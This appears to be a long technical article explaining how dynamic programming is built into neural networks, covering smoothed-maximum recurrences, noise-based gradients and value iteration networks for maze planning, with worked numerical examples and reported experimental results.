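# Dynamic programming inside neural networks: can it give them algorithmic reasoning?

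## Dynamic programming and the dispute over building it into neural networks

Dynamic programming (DP) is a method for solving a problem by solving smaller versions of it first, storing the answers, and computing each larger answer from the stored ones. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed it in the 1950s. Programmers use it to find shortest routes, choose what to pack in a knapsack, parse sentences and line up protein sequences. It suits problems where the best solution to the whole contains best solutions to its parts, and where the same parts keep coming up, so that storing their answers saves work.

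Neural networks learn from examples and often fail on inputs unlike those examples. A correct dynamic programming (DP) algorithm doesn't have this weakness, since the same code finds the best route through ten towns or ten thousand. Researchers have tried to make systems that learn from examples and also work reliably on unfamiliar inputs by building DP steps into neural networks. They disagree about how much of the algorithm's correctness carries over to the combined system, and about whether the effort still makes sense now that general language models can write DP programs.

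### The best path through four nodes

A small example has four points, called nodes, joined by one-way links, called edges, each with a score. Node 1 leads to node 2 (score 2) and to node 3 (score 1). Node 2 leads to node 4 (score 1), and node 3 leads to node 4 (score 4). The task is to find the path from node 1 to node 4 with the highest total score. The only two paths are through node 2, which totals 2 + 1 = 3, and through node 3, which totals 1 + 4 = 5. Always taking the highest-scoring next edge would lead through node 2, for a total of 3.

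DP finds the 5 without listing the paths. Write v(i) for the best total on any path from node 1 to node i, and s(j, i) for the score of the edge from j to i. Call j a parent of i if an edge runs from j to i. Then v(1) = 0, and for every other node

v(i) = the maximum, over all parents j of i, of v(j) + s(j, i).

This rule is the recurrence. Applying it to the nodes in order fills in a small table:

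| Node | Options | Best total | Best parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 + 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 + 1 = 3, or 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | 3 |

We can recover the path from the last column by working backward from node 4. Its best parent is 3, and node 3's best parent is 1, so the path is 1, 3, 4. Programmers call this step backtracking.

The example is more general than it looks. Mensch and Blondel (2018) point out in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* that every problem DP solves reduces to finding the highest-scoring path through a graph without cycles. In the knapsack problem, for instance, a node can represent the items considered so far and the capacity left. Each node has an edge for skipping the next item and, if the item fits, an edge for taking it.

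Two facts about the maximum make the recurrence correct, and Mensch and Blondel's proof relies on both. First, adding the same amount to every option does not change which option is best, so max(a + c, b + c) = max(a, b) + c. The algorithm can therefore find the best way to reach node 3 before it looks at the edge from 3 to 4. Second, the maximum of a large collection equals the maximum of the maxima of its groups, so each node can discard its losing routes. These are the distributive and associative laws, with "add" meaning take the maximum and "multiply" meaning add. Mathematicians call this system max-plus arithmetic. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tropical Attention* that most known DP algorithms use either this system or the version that takes minimums.

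If v is correct at all the parents of a node, the recurrence makes it correct at that node. It is correct at node 1 by definition, so it is correct at every node in a graph of any size. The saving also grows with the size of the graph. Twenty copies of the four-node graph joined end to end have 1,048,576 paths but only 80 edges, and the recurrence uses each edge once.

The guarantee holds only if the scores are right and the score of an edge does not depend on how the traveller got there. If an edge out of node 3 in some larger graph had a higher score only for travellers who had passed through node 2, v(3) would no longer hold enough information. Somebody would have to define new subproblems, such as "at node 3, having visited node 2". Picking subproblems that make the recurrence true is usually the hard part of DP, and in classical practice a person does it.

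### Networks, gradients and attention

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations, arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient is the list of rates at which the error changes as each parameter changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the output back to the input, so every operation has to pass back usable gradient information.

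The best path in a DP changes only in jumps as the scores vary. In the four-node graph, raising s(3, 4) from 4 to 4.1 leaves the best path unchanged, and so does lowering it to 2.1. Below 2, the best path switches to the route through node 2. A network that supplied this score would get a gradient of zero almost everywhere, with no indication of whether to raise or lower it. The usual remedy is to replace the maximum with a smoothed maximum, which changes gradually with its inputs.

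A graph neural network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each node and updates it in rounds. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) gives the usual form. One learned function computes a message along each edge from the vectors at its two ends and any information attached to the edge. Each node then pools its incoming messages, and a second learned function combines the result with the node's old vector. Because every edge and every round use the same functions, the network can run on larger graphs and for more rounds than it was trained on. These updates resemble the DP recurrence, with v(j) + s(j, i) as the message and the maximum as the pooling. Researchers call such a match between a network's structure and an algorithm's steps algorithmic alignment.

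Attention is the central operation of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. For each item in the input, such as a word, it computes a similarity score with every item, uses softmax to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the items' vectors. Softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) describes a transformer as a graph neural network in which every item is a neighbour of every other.

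But softmax's weighted average falls below the true maximum, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. If the two totals from the example, 3 and 5, are also used as the scores, their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88, and the average is 4.76. If there are instead a hundred totals of 3 alongside the 5, the weight on the 5 falls to about 7%, and the average is 3.1. Hashemi and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary transformers on longer algorithmic inputs to this blurring. A network can learn to magnify its scores, which sharpens the weights, but a magnification that is enough for ten candidates may not be enough for ten thousand, and very sharp weights bring back the problem with gradients.

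### Three designs

The most direct way to combine DP with a neural network is a fixed module. A programmer writes the DP recurrence into the network by hand, and the network learns only the scores that go in. For the four-node example, a network might take an aerial photograph and output four numbers, one per road, and the recurrence would then find the highest-scoring path. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues, 2026) builds such a layer for the knapsack problem. A learned network supplies the value of each item, and the layer applies the knapsack recurrence to those values, with the weights and the capacity given. The recurrence is as reliable on a thousand items as on ten, but the learned scores may not be. If the network puts the edge from 3 to 4 at 1.5 when its true score is 4, the module returns the path through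 node 2. That path is the correct answer for the scores the module received, but its true score is 3, and the best path scores 5.

In the design with a learned step, the programmer fixes only the structure of the computation, typically a repeated graph neural network layer, and training determines what the layer computes. Training often includes hints, which are the intermediate states of a known algorithm, as targets for each round. The layer's vectors can carry far more information than the single number per edge that a fixed module accepts. However, the layer may learn a rule other than the intended one, so this design lacks the fixed module's guarantee of following the algorithm.

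Mylonas and Spyropoulos observed this in a network trained on insertion sort, which is not a DP, but any learned step carries the same risk. They trained the standard network from CLRS, a widely used benchmark of textbook algorithms, on lists of 16 numbers with hints, and decoded its internal vectors partway through. By step 4 the vectors already decoded to a sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, while insertion sort itself finished none of those inputs before step 14. The network had learned a shortcut to the output and made little use of the hints.

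Their replacement lays the numbers out in a chain and forces every node into one of a few discrete states after each step. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly. This generalisation to longer lists depended on prior knowledge of the algorithm, since the same design failed even at length 16 without extra supervision on the state of the algorithm's inner loop. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for networks that emulate algorithms compelling, but notes that the supporting proofs remain specific to particular architectures and families of algorithms.

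In the remaining design, which has no module, a general language model reads the problem as text and either reasons through it in words (chain of thought) or writes a program. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these routes using six models on 40 algorithmic tasks, including DP. The models answered correctly 17.2% of the time when they reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote code and traced through it in words, and 48.8% when a computer ran the same code. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were small or already old, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current systems. The more informative result is that writing the method as code barely improved accuracy unless a computer ran it.

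Stronger models do much better at finding the method. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one that none of the 139 university teams solved. For that problem, about liquid flowing through a network of ducts to a set of reservoirs, the model gave each reservoir a priority value, used DP to find the best duct settings for those values, and searched over the values in an outer loop. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a leading programming contest, where the best human scored 498.27. Contest entries are programs, so when one uses DP, the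 model writes the recurrence as code and an ordinary computer runs it. A correct recurrence therefore works at any input size that time and memory allow.

### Four kinds of change between training and test

A test is out of distribution when its inputs differ systematically from the training data. Hashemi and colleagues count a model as generalising if its error on such a test stays comparable to its error on familiar inputs. Inputs can differ in several ways, and a system can handle one kind of difference but fail on another.

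A test of size generalisation uses inputs that have more parts than the training inputs, with numbers from the same range. For example, a network trains on graphs of 10 nodes and is tested on graphs of 100.

**Larger values.** The inputs are as long as before, but contain numbers larger than any in training. If every score in the four-node example is multiplied by 100, the recurrence finds the same path, with a total score of 500. A learned layer that has only added numbers below 10 may not find that path or compute its score correctly.

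**New combinations of known parts** include sentences that put known words into an unseen nesting of known phrases. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of language research, lists this as compositional generalisation.

A test on **new families or levels** uses material from a group that was left out of training entirely. Biologists sort RNA molecules into families by common ancestry, and a fair test of a structure predictor holds out whole families. For a game-playing system, the equivalent is a level it has never played.

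A fixed module handles larger sizes and values directly, as long as the scores stay accurate. New combinations and new families are difficult mainly for the network that produces the scores, and a perfect recurrence helps that network only indirectly. The recurrence can rule out impossible answers, such as a path with a missing edge, but it cannot correct a wrong score.

### The dispute

Supporters expect a network that contains an algorithm's steps to inherit the algorithm's correctness on inputs of any size, and to need less data because it does not have to discover those steps from examples. Veličković and Blundell (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, argue that networks could generalise as algorithms do if they mimicked them better. They point to XLVIN, a network with a learned planning step, which needed less data than more traditional methods of learning by trial and reward. Veličković's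 later essay in The Gradient, *Neural algorithmic reasoning* (2023), describes a network first trained to imitate flow algorithms on small synthetic graphs. It then beat earlier graph networks at classifying blood vessels in a mouse brain, on a graph 180,000 times larger, which is a good result but still far from correctness at any size.

Opponents reply that the builder must know the right structure beforehand, and that anyone who knows it could run the algorithm instead. Veličković grants that a network trained to copy an algorithm will never outperform the algorithm itself, and quotes a reviewer who was "just not sure that this research should even exist". Opponents add that the scores are still learned and can be wrong, and that general models that write and run their own DP may need no module. This last objection is strongest where the problem is fully stated, as in a programming contest.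 It is weaker where the scores must first be computed from pixels or molecular sequences, because a program written by a language model needs those scores too.

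## How a dynamic program is made differentiable

A network that computes scores from pixels or molecular sequences improves only if each training error is used to correct particular scores. When the dynamic program is a fixed module, its recurrence lies between the score network and the final error, so backpropagation has to pass through it. The ordinary maximum in the recurrence blocks backpropagation.

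### Why the best path gives no gradient

In the earlier example, the score network gives the edge from 3 to 4 a score of 1.5 instead of 4, so the module returns the path through node 2. Raising s(3, 4) enough, or lowering the scores on the other path enough, would correct this. But the returned path does not change until s(3, 4) reaches 2, so any error that depends only on the path has a gradient of zero. At 2, where the two paths tie, the derivative does not exist.

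The total score of the best path has a more useful gradient than the path itself. With the correct scores, that total is s(1, 3) + s(3, 4). It rises by 0.1 if either of these scores rises by 0.1, and small changes to the other two scores have no effect on it. Its gradient is therefore 1 for each edge on the best path and 0 for every other edge, so the gradient identifies the path. The general result is the envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026) uses the theorem to tune the design of a sensing system while an exact DP finds the best way to operate it. The method keeps the ordinary maximum and still gets an unbiased gradient, because the aim is to improve the best total itself. Smoothing is needed when the error depends on the path, for instance when a later layer takes the path as input.

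### The maximum as a choice of probabilities

Mensch and Blondel begin by rewriting the ordinary maximum. Give each option a probability, and take the average of the options weighted by those probabilities. The largest average comes from putting probability 1 on the best option, so the maximum of a list equals the best weighted average. Their smoothed maximum subtracts a penalty Ω, which is lowest when the probabilities are even:

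smoothed max(x) = the maximum, over all probabilities q, of q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ − Ω(q).

The penalty has to be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat stretches. Exactly one set of probabilities is then best, and it changes continuously with the options' values. By the envelope theorem, these probabilities are also the gradient of the smoothed maximum.

One common penalty is the negative entropy, Ω(q) = γ(q₁ log q₁ + … + qₙ log qₙ), where γ sets the strength of the smoothing. The smoothed maximum is then γ log(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ)), and the probabilities are the softmax weights that attention uses. At node 4 the options are 3 and 5. With γ = 1 the smoothed maximum is log(e³ + e⁵), about 5.127, and the probabilities are 0.119 and 0.881. The weighted average of the options is only 4.76, and subtracting the negative penalty adds the other 0.365. Because this penalty is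 never positive, the smoothed maximum is never below the true maximum.

The other penalty is the squared norm, Ω(q) = (γ/2)(q₁² + … + qₙ²). If the values of two options differ by d, the better one gets probability (1 + d/γ)/2, capped at 1. At node 4 the difference is 2, so with γ = 1 the cap applies and the path through node 3 gets probability 1. The smoothed maximum is 5 − 1/2 = 4.5. Unlike softmax, this penalty can give an option a probability of exactly zero. Its smoothed maximum is always below the true one.

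### Smoothing inside the recurrence

The obvious plan is to apply the smoothed maximum once, to the totals of all complete paths. That is hopeless for large graphs, since twenty copies of the example already have more than a million paths. Mensch and Blondel instead put the smoothed maximum in the recurrence itself:

v(i) = the smoothed maximum, over all parents j of i, of v(j) + s(j, i).

The smoothed program takes one pass over the edges, like the original. At each node it also stores the probability that the smoothed maximum assigns to each parent.

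A second pass, from the final node back to the start, computes the gradient. The final node starts with a weight of 1 and divides it among its parents according to the stored probabilities. Each parent adds up the weight it receives from its children and divides the sum among its own parents in the same way. The weight that crosses an edge is the derivative of the final value with respect to that edge's score. In the example with entropy, node 4 sends 0.881 to node 3 and 0.119 to node 2, and both pass everything on to node 1. Raising s(3, 4) by 0.01 therefore raises the smoothed total by about 0.0088.

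The weight on each edge is also the probability that a random walker crosses it, if the walker starts at the last node and repeatedly steps back to a parent chosen using the stored probabilities. Mensch and Blondel prove that the gradient of the smoothed total is the expected path, which is the average of all paths weighted by their probability under this walk. As γ shrinks to zero, the walker always picks the best parent and the second pass becomes ordinary backtracking.

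A network can use either the smoothed total or the expected path. The expected path now responds to small changes in the scores. In the example, the weight of 0.881 increases with s(3, 4) at a rate of 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.105, whereas the rate for the hard path was zero. Training through the expected path needs second derivatives of the smoothed total. Mensch and Blondel compute only the combination of these derivatives that backpropagation uses, which takes roughly twice the computation of training through the total alone. On the graph for labelling sequences, their hand-written passes ran up to 50 times faster than PyTorch's automatic ones.

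### Learning scores from correct paths

When the training data include the correct paths, the smoothed total is enough for training. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the smoothed total minus the score of the correct path. Its gradient is the expected path minus the correct path. In the faulty network, with s(3, 4) at 1.5 and γ = 1, the smoothed total is 3.474 and the correct path scores 2.5, so the loss is 0.974. The walker takes the correct path with probability 0.378, so the gradient is −0.622 on both edges of the correct path and +0.622 on both edges of the other. A training step therefore raises s(1, 3) and s(3, 4) and lowers s(1, 2) and s(2, 4). Training through the hard module could not make this repair.

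With entropy and γ = 1, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct path. It is much older than the smoothed recurrence, and people use it to train conditional random fields, which John Lafferty and colleagues introduced in 2001 for labelling sequences. A conditional random field gives each possible labelling a probability proportional to the exponential of its total score. The usual algorithm replaces every score by its exponential, then runs the DP with addition in place of the maximum and multiplication in place of addition. The entropy version of the smoothed recurrence gives the same probabilities but works with the scores directly, which avoids the numerical problems of multiplying many exponentials. Mensch and Blondel's framework adds other penalties, for which there was no ready-made algorithm.

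They tested both penalties on finding names of people, places and organisations in news text in four languages. A neural network scored the words and the smoothed DP scored the sequence of labels. In English, the loss above gave an F1 score, a standard accuracy measure out of 100, of 90.80 with entropy and 90.86 with the squared norm. Entropy was about one point ahead in Spanish, German and Dutch. The choice of penalty made little difference to accuracy, but the squared norm made it easier to see which labels the model was unsure about, because it gave most other labels zero probability.

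Mensch and Blondel's music experiment shows the benefit of a gradient through DP more clearly. They aligned recordings of ten Bach pieces with their scores using dynamic time warping, a DP that lines up two sequences. A simple classifier estimated which key was sounding in each slice of audio, and its estimates supplied the costs. They trained on nine pieces and tested on the tenth, in rotation. On the held-out pieces, random costs gave an average deviation of 14.64 from the annotated alignment, and a classifier trained beforehand on its own gave 3.69. Training the classifier through the smoothed DP cut this to 1.07. They used smoothing only for training and tested with the exact DP. The sample was small, and results varied widely between pieces.

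### Why only entropy gives a consistent answer

The recurrence smooths at each node instead of over all complete paths, and the two methods generally give different values. With the squared norm, they differ even on the four-node graph. Smoothing over the two complete paths gives 4.5, while the recurrence gives 4.0 at node 4 because it also smooths at nodes 2 and 3. Each of those nodes has only one parent, and a smoothed maximum over a single option subtracts 1/2. With entropy, a single option carries no penalty, and both calculations give 5.127.

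The disagreement can also change the probabilities. If three routes all score 5 and γ = 1, applying the squared-norm maximum to all three at once gives a value of 4.83 and assigns each route a probability of 1/3. Merging two of them first and then merging the result with the third, as a recurrence would if two routes met earlier in the graph, lowers the value to 4.64. The third route then gets a probability of 0.625, and the other two get 0.1875 each. With entropy, both methods give a value of 5 + log 3 and assign each route a probability of 1/3.

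With an entropy penalty, merging in stages gives the same result as merging all at once, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. The next node exponentiates the inner result log(eᵃ + eᵇ) and recovers eᵃ + eᵇ. This is the associative law, which ordinary DP needs in order to be correct. It also needs the distributive law, which holds for any penalty. The original correctness proof therefore still holds with entropy when the smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one.

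Mensch and Blondel also prove the converse, for penalties that apply one function ω to each probability and add up the results. If merging in stages always gives the same answer as merging at once, then the penalty for choosing among three routes must equal the penalty for choosing in two stages. For any two probabilities a and b with a + b at most 1, this means

ω(a) + ω(b) = ω(a + b) + (a + b) × [ω(a/(a + b)) + ω(b/(a + b))].

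The first term on the right is the penalty for choosing the group, and the second is the penalty for choosing within it, weighted by the group's probability. Information theorists had already shown that the equation's only solutions are ω(x) = γx log x. For any other penalty, there are three numbers whose merged result depends on the order of merging, and Mensch and Blondel use them to build a small graph on which local and global smoothing give different results.

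Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues extended the result to the knapsack problem. Entropy is the only choice for which the smoothed answer stays the same when the items are listed in a different order. This is an argument for entropy, since the order of items in a knapsack has no meaning. But the squared norm can rule options out, and which property matters more depends on the task.

### What happens as the problem grows

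A smoothing strength that is harmless on a small problem can give poor results on a large one. If K copies of the four-node graph are joined end to end, so that the last node of one copy is the first node of the next, the best path goes through node 3 in every copy and beats the alternative by 2 each time. With entropy and γ = 1, the walker gets each copy right with probability 0.881, so it gets all of them right with probability 0.881^K.

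| Copies | True best total | Smoothed total | Probability of the best path | Excess over the true total if both routes tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.13 | 0.881 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 50 | 51.3 | 0.28 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 500 | 512.7 | 0.000003 | 69.3 |

Each copy adds 0.127 to the smoothed total beyond the true total. If the two routes in each copy tie, each copy adds log 2, about 0.693, the most that two options can add. The weight on any single edge does not get worse, since the edge from 3 to 4 still gets 0.881 in every copy. The problem may therefore hardly affect a network trained to get individual edges right, but it will affect one that needs the whole path or the total.

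The excess can also reverse a decision. Suppose both routes in every copy score 5, and add one edge that runs from the start of the chain straight to its end, with a score of 5K + 1 for K copies. That edge is the best path by 1 point at every size. The walker takes it with probability 0.58 when there is one copy, 0.40 when there are two, and only 0.3% when there are ten, because the smoothed recurrence adds up the weight of 1,024 slightly worse paths. A network whose smoothed DP chose correctly on small graphs would therefore choose wrongly on larger ones, even though the best path's lead had not shrunk.

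The squared norm has a similar fault. With a margin of 2 in every copy and γ = 1, it puts probability 1 on the best path through the chain at any length. But each node on the path subtracts 1/2 from the total, which biases the result toward short paths. Ten copies have a true best total of 50 but a smoothed total of 40, so a direct edge from start to end with a score of 45 would get all the probability. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues remove this bias by shifting the penalty to zero for a choice made with probability 1, though tied routes still add 0.25 per copy to the total.

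Mensch and Blondel's general bound on the error is proportional to the number of nodes. Marshall, Cho and Hegde (2022) ran into this problem in *Differentiable Design With Dynamic Programming*, where they trained a network to generate 64-by-64 images of solar-cell materials in which the shortest path from top to bottom had a required length. Each image takes 4,096 DP updates, and they describe the smoothed values on such long programs as "extremely inaccurate". The smoothing error can push the scores in the wrong direction. In the chain of 100 tied copies, the true total is 500 and the smoothed one is 569. If the target is 550, training on the smoothed total lowers the scores even though the true total needs to go up.

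Their remedy takes the size and sign of the error from the exact DP and uses the smoothed DP only for the direction in which each score should move. Marshall and colleagues found they needed this correction to get accurate gradients for the materials problem, and with it the generator learned to produce images with the required path lengths. The same correction worked better than a trained graph neural network when they used gradients to redesign the levels of a simple game.

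### The price of less smoothing

Lowering γ is the simplest way to reduce these errors. At γ = 0.25, the best path through 100 copies of the chain already has probability 0.97. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues show that, for the knapsack layer, the gap between smoothed and exact choices shrinks exponentially as entropy smoothing is weakened, and that with squared-norm smoothing the gap reaches exactly zero while the smoothing strength is still positive.

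But a sharper choice is less sensitive to its inputs. In the four-node graph, the sensitivity of the expected path to s(3, 4) falls from 0.105 at γ = 1 to 0.0013 at γ = 0.25 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at γ = 0.1. With the squared norm, it is exactly zero whenever the gap between the two paths exceeds γ. So when the squared norm selects a single path, which is its appeal, it also brings back the flat regions that smoothing was meant to remove.

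*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) demonstrates this with a quadratically smoothed solver. The gradient of regret, which measures how much worse a decision is than the best one under the true costs, was zero at smoothing strengths below 1 and non-zero above 1. The paper recommends minimising a substitute loss instead. The loss from correct paths described earlier also avoids the vanishing gradient. In the faulty four-node example, its gradient approaches −1 and +1 as γ shrinks, because the predicted path is wrong and the loss compares it directly with the right one. However, somebody must supply the right paths. If the only feedback is a reward or a final answer several layers later, the gradient has to go through the expected path, and the flat spots become a problem.

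A later layer trained on a blend, such as 0.881 of one route and 0.119 of another, may also do badly when it receives a single route at test time. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues avoid this in their layer by sampling one selection from the smoothed probabilities in the forward pass and computing gradients as if the layer had output the average. This gradient only approximates the true one, but the later layers train on the same kind of input they receive at test time.

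### Adding noise to the scores

Another way to get gradients leaves the solver unchanged. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the scores, run the exact solver, and average the solutions over many draws. As the scores change, the solution for any single draw still jumps, but the share of draws that give each solution changes smoothly. If every edge in the four-node graph gets independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the solver picks the path through node 3 in 84% of draws, and a small increase in s(3, 4) raises that share a little. The derivative of the average has a formula that uses only the noisy solutions and the noise that produced them, so a program can estimate it without access to the solver's internal steps.

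The link with entropy is exact in the simplest case, picking one item from a list, where noise from the Gumbel distribution gives the softmax probabilities. For paths with noise on the edges there is no such formula, and the program has to estimate the average by sampling. Problem size is also an issue with noise. With the Gaussian noise above, the chance that all ten copies in a chain come out right is about 0.18, lower than with entropy at γ = 1.

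Berthet and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 images of terrain from the game Warcraft, each showing a 12-by-12 map. A network had to predict the cost of each square from the image, and its training data included the shortest paths but not the costs. With one noisy solver run per example, the network accurately predicted shortest paths on test maps after a few passes through the data. This is evidence that a network can learn good costs from images, but the maps were all the same size, so the experiment didn't test larger ones. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues object that noise-based methods often need many solver runs, and their smoothed recurrence gave better decisions on knapsack problems.

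The amount of noise must be chosen as carefully as the smoothing strength. In an image-classification test, Berthet and colleagues found that a wide range of noise levels worked, but very high or very low noise hurt both training and test results. Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, explain that a good noise level can become a bad one during training, because it stays fixed while the network's scores may grow or shrink. If the noise is tiny compared with the scores, every run returns the same path and the gradient estimate is zero. If it is huge, the path depends only on the noise.

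Spitzer and Sanson's fix is to rescale the scores before adding noise, either to a fixed overall length or to a length below a cap. This does not change the best path, because every score is multiplied by the same positive number. On one of three shortest-path datasets, the noise method without rescaling had a regret of 125.57%, meaning that its paths cost more than twice as much as the best ones. Rescaling cut that to 13.10% or 15.72%, depending on the version. On the other two datasets, it reduced regret by a percentage point or two. Spitzer and Sanson also trained a network to predict the costs accurately, without using a solver in training. Its regret on the first dataset was 19.79%, worse than with either version of rescaling, but on the other two it slightly beat the noise method even after rescaling.

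## Value iteration networks in mazes

In the Warcraft experiment, a network predicted the cost of each square on a map, and an exact solver outside the network found the route. In *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), Tamar, Wu and colleagues instead built the planner from network layers. The layers imitate value iteration, a dynamic programming algorithm for planning sequences of moves, and are trained along with the rest of the network. Mazes became the usual test for this design and its successors because a shortest-path program can supply the right answers and experimenters can make a maze as large as they like.

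### Value iteration on a grid

In the four-node example, every edge ran one way, which gave an order for filling in the table. A maze has no such order because a traveller can walk back and forth between two squares, so the value of each depends on the value of the other. Value iteration therefore updates all the squares at once, repeatedly.

Suppose that an agent receives a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in square s, and that P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of ending up in square s′. A discount δ, slightly below 1, makes a reward worth a little less for each step of delay. Starting with V₀ = 0 everywhere, value iteration computes

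Value iteration updates the estimated value of each square s in the maze using Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + δ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′)], where Vₙ(s) is the estimate after n updates, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in square s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to square s′, and δ is the discount factor.

Vₙ(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from square s in n steps. Each subproblem pairs a square with a number of remaining steps, so the subproblems can be solved in order of increasing n. As n grows, the values settle, and the best action in each square is the one with the highest expected total.

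An agent moves left or right along a corridor of four squares, A to D, with the goal just after D. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal, and its discount factor is 0.9.

| Iteration | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each iteration spreads information about the goal by one square. Square A is four steps from the goal, so nothing in the table favours going right from there until the fourth iteration. An agent 100 steps from the goal needs 100 iterations before its choice of move can depend on where the goal is.

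### The same update as a network layer

A convolution slides a small window, here 3 by 3 squares, across an image and computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside it at every position. Tamar and colleagues observed that an iteration of value iteration on a grid has this form. For the action "move east", if the weights are 1 on the eastern neighbour's reward, 0.9 on its value and zero on everything else, the weighted sum is the total the agent gets by moving east. Each action has its own set of weights and produces its own output image, called a channel. Taking the largest number across the channels at each square completes the iteration. The network does this K times with the same weights, using each result as the value image for the next iteration.

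A value iteration network (VIN) learns the rewards and window weights used in this loop. A small convolutional network turns the picture of the map into an image of rewards. The window weights need not be probabilities or match real moves. The update is therefore learned, but it must always be a weighted sum followed by a maximum. After K iterations, a final layer converts the channels at the agent's square into a probability for each move.

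The network takes an ordinary maximum over actions, without smoothing. This works because the loop passes on values, which have usable gradients, as the total score of the best path does. But at each square the error signal flows back only through the winning action, which caused problems when researchers made the loop longer.

### The original experiments

Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 grids with randomly placed obstacles and trained the network to copy the moves on seven shortest paths in each. They then tested it on new grids against two convolutional networks that had no planning loop. An attempt succeeded if the moves led to the goal without hitting an obstacle.

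| Map size | Iterations (K) | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The VIN outperformed the fully convolutional network on the largest maps even though its choice differed from the recorded move more often, 11% of the time compared with 9%. Many squares have more than one good move, so a mismatch can be harmless, and the VIN's errors fell on less important parts of the route. Sharing one set of weights across all iterations also helped, especially when data were scarce. With a fifth of the training data on 16-by-16 maps, the VIN succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a version with separate weights for each iteration.

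In another test the networks learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), without recorded paths. They received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. Training began with goals one step away and moved on to farther ones. On new 8-by-8 maps the VIN reached the goal 90.9% of the time and a convolutional network 86.9%. On 16-by-16 maps the success rates were 82.5% and 33.1%, even though the convolutional network had twice as many training iterations.

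The VIN's advantage depended on the task. Given overhead photographs of Mars, a VIN found routes around steep slopes in 84.8% of cases. A planner that used a separate obstacle detector, trained on true elevation data, succeeded in 90.3%, so misread terrain probably accounts for most of the VIN's failures. In a children's version of Wikipedia, where the task was to find a page by following links, the VIN completed 1,030 of 2,000 searches from the root page, and a network without planning completed 1,025. From random starting pages, the VIN completed 346 of 4,000 searches and the other network completed 304.

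In the grid experiments, the test maps were always the same size as the training maps, and Tamar and colleagues chose K to suit that size. The results show that a VIN can handle new arrangements of obstacles. They don't show whether the loop can represent correct planning, whether training reliably finds the right weights, or whether a trained network works on larger maps.

### Walls as expensive squares

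A VIN applies the same window weights at every square, but moving east has a different effect in an open corridor than beside a wall. The loop therefore cannot represent a wall as a move that fails. Training works around this through the rewards, which Tamar and colleagues found were very negative at obstacles, high at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. A plan may still pass through a wall, but it receives a large negative reward for doing so.

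*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) explains why this breaks down on larger maps. Suppose the learned weights give each step a penalty of 1 and entering a wall an extra penalty of 30. If no detour in the training maps is longer than 20 steps, the best plan always goes around the wall, so these weights fit every training map perfectly. On a larger map, avoiding a wall may require a detour of 50 steps, and the best plan then goes straight through it. More iterations don't help, because the loop already finds the best plan for these penalties, and the wall penalty is too small for the larger map.

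Their remedy is a module called MVProp, which has no negative rewards. A network gives each square a non-negative reward r and a propagation factor p between 0 and 1, and the loop computes

new v(s) = the larger of v(s) and the maximum, over all neighbours s′, of r(s) + p(s) × (v(s′) − r(s)).

In an open square with r = 0, the new value is p times the best neighbour's value, so values fade with distance from the goal as they did in the corridor. A square with p = 0 passes no value on, which is the only way left to represent a wall. This works the same way on a map of any size. The loop has no learned weights of its own, so MVProp is close to a fixed module.

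Nardelli and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, with five runs of each.

| Test maps | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
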